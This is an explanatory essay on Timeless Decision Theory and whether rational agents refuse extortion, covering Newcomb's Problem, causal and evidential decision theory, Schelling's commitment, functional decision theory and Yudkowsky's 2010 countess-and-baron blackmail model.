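# Timeless Decision Theory and the problem of refusing extortion

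## What the problem is, and the ideas needed to follow it

Timeless Decision Theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer, proposed in 2009 and 2010. It belongs to decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies what an agent, such as a person, firm, state or computer program, should do given what it wants and believes. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarizes the theory as the rule that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation behind its choice. People who find the theory attractive expect an agent that follows this rule to refuse extortion, but nobody has yet derived that refusal from a mathematically precise general theory.

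Suppose a threatener learns an embarrassing fact about a target and writes to demand $100 for her silence. Exposure would be as bad for him as losing $500, and sending the letter costs her $5 worth of time and risk. Once he has the letter, he should pay if she means the threat, because losing $100 is better than losing the equivalent of $500. But she would have had little reason to spend the $5 on someone known never to pay, so a target with that reputation would probably have kept both his $100 and his secret.

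The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* has a version of this case in which the threatener predicts people almost perfectly and writes only to those who will pay. Everyone agrees, according to the essay, that a target who can bind himself beforehand not to pay should do it. The argument is over the target who never got round to it and is now holding the letter. (Writers on the subject use "blackmail" and "extortion" interchangeably, and disagree about where exactly to draw the line around either.)

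### Two rules for choosing

Decision theorists represent an agent's preferences with utilities, which are numbers that are higher for outcomes the agent likes better. In simple cases, utility can be measured in dollars. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the target assigns probability *q* to the threatener following through, refusing has an expected utility of −500*q* and paying has an expected utility of −100, so paying is better whenever *q* is above one fifth.

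The result depends on which probabilities go into the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He mistakenly treats his chance of passing as fixed, when studying would raise it. He should use the probability of passing *if* he studies, and two schools of decision theory interpret that "if" differently.

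Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs each outcome by its conditional probability, which is how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent has performed the act. The agent picks the act that would be the best news to learn of. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only what each act would cause, and picks the one whose effects have the highest expected value. The two rules usually agree, because an act that is good news is usually good news because of its effects.

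They lead to different choices in Newcomb's Problem. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) brought it to the attention of other philosophers. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The being put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. The player chooses after the prediction has been made, when the contents can no longer change.

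| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), the player has watched a thousand earlier games in which every prediction was right, so the people who took one box got $1,000,000 and those who took both got $1,000. Under EDT, if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about either sort of player, the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while that of taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

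The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already there or it isn't, and nothing the player does now can change that. If *p* is the probability that it is there, one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and both are worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is (in the jargon, taking both *dominates* taking one). Causal decision theorists concede that people who reason this way end up poorer, but answer that the predictor has decided to reward irrationality. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase of their view, the predictor might as well hand out money to people who believe that the sky is green. In a 2020 survey, 39 percent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one, which is what an agent who follows TDT does.

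EDT has its own problem, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a medical story. Among people who chew gum, 90 percent die of throat abscesses before the age of fifty, against 10 percent of those who don't. Researchers discover a gene that both leads people to chew gum and gives them abscesses. Chewing slightly protects people with and without the gene. Among carriers, 89 percent of those who chew die, against 99 percent of those who don't; among non-carriers, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Learning that one has taken up gum is still bad news, because it suggests that one has the gene. An agent who judges actions only by what they indicate therefore gives up gum and is worse off. Defenders of EDT reply that someone who notices his own craving already has the bad news, so chewing adds nothing to it. But proponents of this "tickle defense" think it also leads an evidential agent to take both of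 Newcomb's boxes.

A threatener who writes only to people she expects to pay is acting like the predictor in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent takes one box in that problem, but he pays the threatener. He already knows that her letter has come, and given that fact, refusing is evidence of a probable $500 loss, while paying is evidence of a $100 loss. A causal agent reaches the same figures by considering the effects of each choice, so he pays too. A theory that recommends refusal must therefore differ from both EDT and CDT.

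### Commitment and credible threats

All this assumes that the threatener would follow through, which isn't obvious. Exposing the secret means more trouble and risk for her, say another $20 worth, and gains her nothing once the target has refused. Assuming that any payment ends the matter, there are four possible outcomes.

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| She never writes | $0 | $0 |
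| She writes, he pays | −$100 | +$95 |
| She writes, he refuses, she exposes him | −$500 | −$25 |
| She writes, he refuses, she lets it drop | $0 | −$5 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. After a refusal, the threatener loses $25 if she carries out the threat and $5 if she drops it, so she drops it. The target can foresee this, so he refuses. She can foresee his refusal, so she never writes, because writing would lose her $5. A threat is *credible* if the threatener would have reason to carry it out after a refusal, and hers is not.

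Extortion is more common than this would suggest, for a reason the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A threatener of this sort has no incentive to carry out the threat, before the event or after it, but she does have an incentive to *bind* herself to carry it out, because if the threat succeeds she will never have to. Schelling remarks that a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

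Binding oneself in this way is commitment, which Schelling describes as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". It is useless unless the other side can see it. In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he is telling the truth when he refuses to go higher, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

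The threatener can use the same device. Suppose she deposits $50 with somebody and forfeits it if she ever lets a refusal go unpunished. After a refusal she now loses $55 by dropping the matter and only $25 by exposing him, so she will expose him. Backward induction now gives the opposite result. He pays because he expects to be exposed if he refuses, and she writes to him because she expects him to pay. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, lists other ways to make a threat credible, such as cutting off one's own freedom of action or manipulating risk. Slantchev also argues that a threat can be credible without hurting the opponent more than the person who carries it out, contrary to common belief. Schelling had made much the same observation with the example of a driver who may get his way by threatening to smash an old car with a new one,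 as long as the other driver believes him.

Targets can commit too. If the target has visibly bound himself to refuse, even a committed threatener can only lose $25 while costing him $500, so she is better off leaving him alone. He need not be completely firm. If a committed threatener thinks he will pay with probability *p*, her letter is worth 95*p* − 25(1 − *p*) dollars to her, which is positive only when *p* is above roughly 0.21. She should therefore expect to lose money by threatening a target who seems likely to refuse four times out of five.

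Schelling argues that all of this depends on the target showing his obstinacy before the threatener commits herself. It does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat she can no longer take back. Refusal protects the target only if the threatener expects it, and by the time he has to act, she has already decided, rightly or wrongly, whether to expect it.

Yudkowsky takes up a game, devised by the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which a player ends up worse off because it would act sensibly when its turn came. Row moves first and can trust Column or play safe. Column then either holds back or takes advantage. If Row trusts Column, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3 when Column holds back, and Row gets 1 and Column gets 4 when Column takes advantage. If Row plays safe, Row gets 3 and Column gets 1 when Column holds back, and each gets 2 when Column takes advantage. Column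 does better by taking advantage in either case. Row foresees this and plays safe, so they get 2 each. Column would gladly give up 0.2 for a device that guaranteed its restraint, because Row would then trust it and Column would get 2.8 instead of 2. McClennen holds Column responsible, since its disposition to maximise at every turn deters Row from trusting it. An extortion target who predictably pays whenever paying costs less than refusing has the same problem.

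Commitment devices take resources to set up, and often none is available. Yudkowsky wants a decision theory that makes them unnecessary, so that the agent does in the moment what it would have been worth committing to. He points out that a causal agent who could commit before the prediction would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would then cause the million to be there. The same agent has no reason to commit to giving up gum. For Yudkowsky this is a real difference between Newcomb's problem and the gum problem, which many philosophers had thought had the same structure, and it is a reason not to treat every one-boxer as a follower of EDT.

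A more familiar reason to refuse is reputation, since refusing now may deter later threats, but this reason can fail when there is a known last threat. In a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978, a chain store has branches in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each, in turn. The store gets 5 in a town where the competitor stays out, 2 where it accommodates an entrant and 0 where it fights one. Fighting early should deter later competitors, and a store that kept out seventeen and accommodated the last three would make 91. But in the twentieth town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it accommodates. Fighting in the nineteenth town is then pointless too, because it can't change what happens in the twentieth. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so the store accommodates every competitor and makes 40. Supporters of TDT want a refusal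 that would hold even in the twentieth town, or in a single encounter.

### What a solution would have to deliver

Yudkowsky developed TDT at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He, his colleagues there and contributors to the web forum LessWrong have done much of the work on whether agents following such theories refuse threats. Game theorists have studied threats since before Schelling, using other tools. Academic philosophers have also taken part, including Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on functional decision theory, TDT's successor, and has criticised the theory. Under functional decision theory, the target of blackmail refuses the demand and lets the secret come out.

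These people disagree partly about what they are evaluating. As Schwarz reports it, the defenders of functional decision theory measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent fares with it. A causal decision theorist evaluates an act in the agent's actual circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way of reconciling the two in Newcomb's Problem, which is to say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box. Someone could say the same of refusing to pay, but the advice to cultivate a disposition to refuse would come too late for a target who has already been threatened.

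Supporters of TDT want a general rule that determines the act from the agent's beliefs, the agent's utilities and a description of the situation, with no special clause about extortion. Anyone can add "never pay a blackmailer" to any theory, but they must then define blackmail, and they still haven't explained why refusing is wise. A sceptic can add that if extortion is defined independently of the rule, the best general rule may favour paying in some cases that meet the definition. If extortion is instead defined as whatever the best rule leads an agent to refuse, then it is true by definition that an agent following the rule refuses extortion. So the claim that the best rule leads an agent to refuse extortion has content only when the rule and the definition are stated separately.

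The rule must also let the agent accept good trades. A grocer withholds bread until the customer pays, so an agent that refused every conditional demand could not buy the bread.

The theory also has to give a determinate answer against an opponent who reasons equally well. The approach is attractive because, if a threatener can work out how the target decides, the target can be credibly resistant to threats simply by deciding in a way that resists them, without a deposit or third party. But the threatener may be just as transparent, and she may resolve to carry out her threats whatever the target is like, in the hope that he will adjust to her. Schelling considers a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so whoever says them first wins. The rule "commit first" doesn't help when both sides follow it. If they bargain by post and each vow binds from the moment of signature,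 both may sign before either letter arrives, leaving them with incompatible positions and no deal.

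## How Timeless Decision Theory chooses

An agent that follows TDT works out what would happen if its reasoning reached each possible conclusion, then acts on the conclusion with the best results. It doesn't need to bind itself beforehand with a vow or a deposit. The calculation uses causal diagrams, which Yudkowsky takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and extends in two ways.

### Causal diagrams and interventions

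A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Yudkowsky's example is a slippery pavement. The season affects how likely it is to rain and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Each variable depends directly only on the variables whose arrows point at it, so the probability of a complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each variable (the upright bar means "given"):

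p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler) × p(slippery | wet)

With Yudkowsky's figures, the probability of a summer day with no rain, the sprinkler on and a wet, slippery pavement is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.8, or a little under 5 percent.

A wet pavement is evidence of rain, unless the observer wet it with a hose. Pearl represents the hosing with an operation called *do*, which deletes every arrow into the wetness variable, sets it to the chosen value, and recalculates only what lies downstream. The factor p(wet | rain, sprinkler) disappears, so the season and the rain keep their old probabilities and only the slipperiness changes.

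In this notation, EDT and CDT differ only in the do operator. If *x* stands for an outcome and *u*(*x*) for its utility, the expected utility of an act *a* is Σ *u*(*x*) p(*x* | *a*) under EDT and Σ *u*(*x*) p(*x* | do(*a*)) under CDT, where Σ means "add up over all outcomes". A causal agent in Newcomb's Problem cuts the arrows into his own act, which removes the act's link to the state of mind that the predictor examined. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full whichever act he imagines, so he takes both boxes.

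### A node for the output of a computation

Suppose that two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has checked every transistor in both machines. A reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, but she hasn't worked it out, so she gives each a probability of one half. She should expect both machines to show the same answer, because they are doing the same multiplication. But in an ordinary causal diagram, her complete knowledge of both machines leaves nothing that could connect the two displays, so she would have to treat them as independent. She would then give a probability of one quarter to the Mongolian machine showing 669186 while the one on Neptune shows 669168. She would value a bet that paid $100 on that combination at $25, even though it isn't worth ten cents.

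Yudkowsky repairs the diagram by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The observer can't see this node directly, but she can learn its value from either display. The node represents her uncertainty about what follows logically from things she already knows, and it belongs in the diagram because that uncertainty behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. Yudkowsky denies that including the node implies that the number exists somewhere in space and physically acts on the machines.

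His other change is to treat the agent's decision in the same way. The agent represents its choice as the output of an abstract computation, with arrows to every physical process that runs the computation or predicts its result. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Andy whose mind runs on a computer, so that other people can copy it exactly. Experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m. and put the copy through Newcomb's Problem. They fill the opaque box if the copy takes only that box, and at 8 a.m. they let the original Andy choose. The diagram has two paths from the computation to the payoff:

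- output of Andy's computation → the copy's choice → contents of the opaque box → payoff
- output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice at 8 a.m. → payoff

An outside observer also needs such a link, because anyone who saw Andy take one box would expect it to be full. Yudkowsky describes a causal decision theorist, Bob, who watches a thousand games and correctly infers the contents of the box from each player's choice. When his own turn comes, Bob switches to a diagram in which his choice is not connected to the prediction. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case.

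### The decision formula

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* contains the rule in one line:

argmax[*A* in Actions] Σ[*O* in Outcomes] Utility(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

*A* is an action the agent could take, and *O* is a possible outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by a probability and adds up the results. "Argmax" means it takes the action with the highest total. The symbol □→ means "if this were true, that would be true". To find each probability, the agent sets the node for its computation's output to *A*, cuts the arrows into that node, and recalculates everything downstream. "Rest of universe" covers what the agent holds fixed, including the known starting state of its computation.

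The formula has to refer to itself, because "this computation" is the calculation that the formula describes. Yudkowsky does this with a standard technique from mathematical logic, and the agent doesn't need to know its output in advance. The agent performs the same surgery as under CDT, but on the output of a computation instead of on a physical act.

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky describes the procedure in words. He postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to ratifiability, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea that a choice should still look best to someone who knows they are about to make it.

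### Newcomb's Problem, the gum and the twin

If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters put in the million, and Andy collects $1,000,000. If the output is "both boxes", the copy takes both, the opaque box stays empty, and Andy collects $1,000. Andy therefore takes one box. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoffs are the same as under EDT, but Andy calculates them by following the arrows from the output instead of treating his act as evidence.

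Most predictors don't run copies of the agent they are predicting. Yudkowsky points out that the young Gauss could find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time, and a predictor can take similar short cuts. She can ignore the colour of the walls in Andy's room, for instance, because it has no bearing on his reasons. When a prediction is good but fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, because causal diagrams are poorly suited to representing uncertainty about related mathematical facts. This limitation matters for extortion because no human threatener runs an exact copy of her target.

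The causal diagram has different arrows in the chewing-gum case, which Yudkowsky calls Solomon's Problem after an older version about King Solomon. He supposes that people without the gene reason evidentially and avoid gum, while carriers use another procedure, which outputs "chew".

- gene → which computation a person runs → whether the person chews
- gene → risk of an abscess
- output of that computation → whether the person chews → risk of an abscess

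No arrow leads from the output of anyone's computation to the gene. If an agent starts out thinking there is an even chance that he has the gene, his estimate therefore stays the same whichever output he imagines. His risk of death is then (89 + 8)/2 = 48.5 percent if he chews gum and (99 + 11)/2 = 55 percent if he doesn't. Chewing is also the better choice at any other starting probability, because it lowers the risk of death for both carriers and non-carriers.

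Yudkowsky also diagnoses the evidential agent's mistake. A carrier who thinks "if I avoided gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene" imagines his own procedure reaching a new conclusion while the same procedure still reaches the old one in every other carrier. If he imagined all of them switching together, avoiding gum would no longer be evidence that he lacks the gene.

The example is awkward, though, because if everyone who had read the study reasoned causally, they would all chew, and chewing would no longer indicate anything. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make a similar complaint about the better-known version with smoking and a lesion that causes cancer. In a population of evidential agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters the agent from smoking could not exist. They call the problem badly confused and advise philosophers to drop it. The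 example is therefore weak evidence against EDT, but it does show that TDT and EDT are different theories.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares set an agent against a psychological twin who she knows reasons exactly as she does. They choose once, in separate rooms, without communicating. The agent's payoffs are:

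| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's Problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A causal agent defects because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. Under TDT, a single output node has arrows to both players' choices, so when the agent considers changing one choice, the other changes too. She cooperates because the output "cooperate" is worth $1,000,000 and "defect" is worth $1,000.

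Against a machine permanently set to cooperate, she defects and takes $1,001,000, because no arrow runs from her output to the machine's move. Her cooperation in the other case therefore doesn't come from goodwill. In an intermediate case, the opponent follows her choice with probability *r* and otherwise does the opposite. Cooperating is then worth *r* × $1,000,000 and defecting *r* × $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,001,000, so she cooperates if *r* is above 50.05 percent, the same threshold as in Newcomb's Problem. Yudkowsky presents the result as a formal version of "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they will reason to the same answer should cooperate.

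All three calculations involve supposing that a fixed computation has an output other than its actual one, which is as logically impossible as a different product for 678 × 987. Yudkowsky criticises the causal agent for imagining a contradiction, in which Andy and his copy run the same computation but choose differently. But an agent who follows TDT also imagines something impossible whenever it considers an option that it will end up rejecting. Yudkowsky replies that this agent doesn't yet know which of its options is impossible, whereas the causal agent's contradiction is obvious. He also concedes that observation cannot settle which theory is right, because the theories give different results for choices that nobody makes. He therefore argues for TDT largely on the basis of how well its followers do.

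### The case from reflective consistency

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one. Causal decision theory is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's Problem, because a causal agent that expected to face the problem would rewrite itself to take only one box if it could. An agent that follows TDT already takes one box, so it doesn't wish for a different algorithm there.

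Evidential agents have the opposite problem, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Subjects in a blind trial each drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other an unconscious desire for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among past subjects who chose each flavour, 90 percent had drunk the matching soda. An evidential agent eats chocolate, because its expected payoff is $900,000 given that choice and $101,000 given vanilla. If it could bind itself before drinking, however, it would choose vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda it will get. Committing to vanilla would be worth an expected $501,000, against $500,000 for chocolate. An agent that follows TDT eats vanilla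 whether it decides before or after drinking, because in its causal graph no arrow leads from its decision to the soda.

Causal agents may even pay to avoid learning whether the predictor has already moved. Suppose that in one game out of ten the predictor fills the opaque box only after seeing the player's choice. A causal agent who doesn't know which kind of game he is in takes only that box, because a 10 percent chance of causing a million dollars to appear is worth far more than $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so the agent wins the million in every game. If a friend tells him that the predictor has already moved, he takes both boxes. The predictor foresees that too, so the agent gets only $1,000, and he would therefore pay the friend to keep quiet.

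A defender of CDT can reply that every theory fails somewhere. Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that will kill a woman's daughter unless she chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. She would do well to rewrite her own reasoning, but nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational. He therefore limits his claim to decision-determined problems, where the only thing about the agent that affects her payoff is what she decides, or would decide, in the problem, and not how she reaches those decisions. Newcomb's Problem qualifies as people usually tell it. Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because his predictor left the box empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin. A threatener who persecuted followers of TDT whatever they did would also fall outside the class.

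CDT does as well as any theory can in a narrower class of problems, where payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. In the wider class, no agent can systematically do better than one who knows what each decision leads to and picks the best. Yudkowsky intends TDT as a general theory that agrees with this agent wherever she has an answer. It is close to true by definition that she does best, so the argument depends on whether the wider class is a fair test.

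In the philosopher James Joyce's account, Rachel takes both boxes and freely admits that she would rather have been like Irene, who takes one and is rich. Joyce argues that Rachel envies the options Irene had, and that she can do so without approving of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky answers that Irene's "type" is only that choice, so Rachel is wishing to be someone who takes one box, not for different genes or a different upbringing.

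Wei Dai, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong, posed a harder case in a comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. A powerful being asks someone to submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against programs that follow TDT. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Each TDT program thinks it equally likely that its opponent is another TDT program or the submitted one. Suppose the submitted program follows CDT and will defect. The TDT programs all make the same choice. If they cooperate, each gets 5 against another TDT program and 0 against the CDT program, an average of 2.5. If they defect, each gets 1 against either opponent. So they cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6. A submitted program that followed TDT would have got only 5, so even a person who follows TDT should submit a CDT program.

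Yudkowsky replied that his claim of reflective consistency does not cover this case, because the TDT programs respond to how the newcomer decides as well as to what it does. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might defect against any CDT newcomer to discourage people from submitting one. He wrote that it was an open problem which side's policy comes first in such a contest. The contest is a version of Schelling's race to commit in which the programs don't need commitment devices.

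### Keeping a promise in the desert

Newcomb's predictor is artificial, so Yudkowsky takes a more natural example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay her when they reach town. She is selfish but a good judge of character. The trip will cost her $20 in food and petrol, so she will take him if she expects him to pay her $100 and leave him if she doesn't. She is acting out of self-interest rather than trying to reward irrationality.

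In Yudkowsky and Soares's higher-stakes version, the driver wants $1,000 and detects lies with 99 percent accuracy, and being left to die is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. A causal agent who reached town would keep his money, since paying gains him nothing once he is safe. An evidential agent would keep it too, because once he knows he is in town, paying is evidence only of losing $1,000. Both can foresee this, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them behind.

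In TDT's causal graph, the output of the hitchhiker's computation has arrows to both the driver's prediction and his action at the cash machine. If the output is "pay", he has a 99 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 percent chance of dying, an expected loss of $10,990. If it is "keep the money", he has a 99 percent chance of dying, an expected loss of $990,000. So he pays, although he has signed nothing and the driver cannot force him to. With these stakes, paying has the lower expected loss even if the driver is right only 50.03 percent of the time.

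Yudkowsky concedes that people sometimes misjudge each other in real encounters. Some honest people blush easily, so a driver may think a man is lying and abandon him when he would have paid. But people can partly predict what others will do, and he thinks this is enough to make CDT the wrong way to calculate.

A threatener sends a letter because she expects her target to pay, just as the driver helps the hitchhiker because she expects him to pay. If the threatener's expectation depends on the output of the target's computation, the output "refuse" tends to prevent the letter, much as the output "pay" tends to bring the ride.

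The formula is hard to apply to a hitchhiker who has already reached town. If he counts his rescue as part of the "rest of universe" that he holds fixed, the driver's prediction is settled and keeping the money saves him $1,000. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves when the diagram is set up correctly, but the formula alone doesn't determine which observations the agent may hold fixed. The same difficulty arises for an extortion target who has already received the letter.

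### Functional decision theory

Wei Dai had already suggested a way round this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that prompted Yudkowsky to publish his summary. Dai imagines an agent as a program that takes all its memories and perceptions as input and returns an output. The agent asks what would follow if the program returned one output rather than another on that particular input. Any other program that uses the agent's program, or is logically equivalent to it, would also run differently. The proposal grew into updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent picks a whole policy in advance. UDT is best known for its answer to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging.

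Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, also deals with outputs for particular inputs. Its equation is easiest to read next to their equation for CDT:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax[*a* in *A*] E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax[*a* in *A*] E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *G* is the diagram of what depends on what, and *x* is what the agent has observed. *A* is the set of available actions, *V* is the value of the outcome, and E is expected value. ACT and OBS are the variables for the agent's physical act and its observation. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) appears on both sides of the second equation. On the left it is the action the agent takes, and on the right it is the name of a node in the agent's model that represents the output of its decision procedure. This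 self-reference is no more of a problem than a computer program containing a correct description of itself.

Under CDT, the agent adds the input *x* to the facts it holds fixed. Under FDT, *x* determines which node the agent operates on, because the model has a separate node for the procedure's output on each possible input. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's Problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1 million in one box only if she expected the player, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 in the other. Causal and evidential agents who see both boxes full take both.

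An agent that follows FDT chooses its output for the input "both boxes are full". If that output is "leave the $1,000", the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other box 99 times out of 100. The remaining time, the agent sees that the other box is empty and takes the $1,000, so it averages $990,010. If the output is "take both", the agent gets $1,001,000 once in a hundred times and $1,000 otherwise, an average of $11,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 when it sees that both boxes are full.

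Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who discussed a problem of this kind in 1978, thought this conclusion absurd and took it as a reason to distrust the argument that one-boxers must be right because they end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that leaving the $1,000 is the same decision as paying the driver after reaching town. Someone who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes has to explain how the two cases differ, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the cases differ only in how they are described.

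The weak point of the equation is *G*, the diagram of logical dependence. Ideally, an agent could work out for itself what else would be true if its procedure had a different output, but nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning from logically impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore require that someone supply the diagram from outside. They note that CDT needs a causal diagram too. However, Pearl has shown how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, and no one has done the same for logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but are somewhat encouraged that people often notice when others are predicting them and take it into account.

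In the problems where FDT does well, the story specifies which way the arrows in the causal diagram point. The predictor studies the player and the driver studies the hitchhiker, and neither the player nor the hitchhiker would gain anything by studying them in return. Extortion stories often don't specify the direction. The threatener may have written because of what the target's reasoning would conclude, or she may have resolved to write whatever he was like, expecting his reasoning to adapt to hers. These possibilities require arrows in opposite directions, and a causal diagram cannot contain both because its arrows may not form a loop.

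## The countess and the baron: Yudkowsky's 2010 model of blackmail

Yudkowsky had run into this difficulty by 2009, when he wrote the post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. He said there that TDT works only when the other party's decision is a function of the agent's choice in the case at hand and nothing else. The problem statement specifies that function in Newcomb's Problem and the hitchhiker problem, and the function follows from symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin.

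### When each choice depends on the other

Suppose that Ann and Ben play a Prisoner's Dilemma and can predict each other well, but are not twins. If Ann expected Ben to cooperate whatever she did, she would defect, because that would earn her more. So she will cooperate only if Ben cooperates exactly when he predicts that she will. Ben reasons the same way about her. To decide, he has to know whether her choice depends on his, but that depends on whether his choice depends on hers, and so on without end.

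Twins can stop the regress because each knows that the other faces the same problem and reasons the same way, so they only have to compare both cooperating with both defecting. A commenter remarked that anyone who may argue from symmetry can solve the dilemma without TDT. Yudkowsky answered that TDT, unlike CDT, entitles an agent to argue that way. Another commenter pointed out that symmetry guarantees only that the players have the same strategy, so they may still make different moves if that strategy is to toss a coin.

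Yudkowsky had no general way to stop the regress when the players have different options, as a threatener and a target do. He also left two other problems unsolved. In one, a predictor asks the loser of a coin toss for $1,000, but would have given them $1,000,000 if they had won and it had expected them to pay after a loss. In the other, ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and whatever division one majority chooses, a new majority can form around a division its members prefer.

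### The baron's four tactics

In 2010 Yudkowsky presented a model of blackmail at a small workshop at the Singularity Institute. The researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote it up that March in *The Blackmail Equation*, warning that his account reflected his own understanding of the model.

The Countess of Rectitude has had an extramarital affair with Baron Chastity, who threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100 units of utility. A payment moves 10 units from her to him. In each cell of the table, the baron's payoff comes first.

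| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

If the baron cannot commit himself, his threat isn't credible, because he ends up 100 better off by staying silent than by disclosing, whatever the countess does. So she keeps her money, and each of them gets 0.

In the model, however, the baron chooses a tactic, a rule that fixes his response to each thing the countess might do. He has two possible responses to payment and two to refusal, so there are four tactics. The countess can only pay or refuse. Each wants to predict the other, which could restart the regress. The baron avoids this by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that the countess already knows he is using it, and then working out her best reply.

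| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Payoffs (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anti-blackmail" | reveals | silent | refuse | 0, 0 |
| "Blabbermouth" | reveals | reveals | refuse | −100, −100 |
| "Not-a-word" | silent | silent | refuse | 0, 0 |
| "Blackmail" | silent | reveals | pay | 10, −10 |

Against the first tactic, she would lose 110 by paying and nothing by refusing. Against the second, she would lose 110 by paying and 100 by refusing. Against the third, paying would gain her nothing. Paying is worthwhile only against the blackmail tactic, where she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. Blackmail is also the only tactic that earns the baron anything, so he adopts it and she pays.

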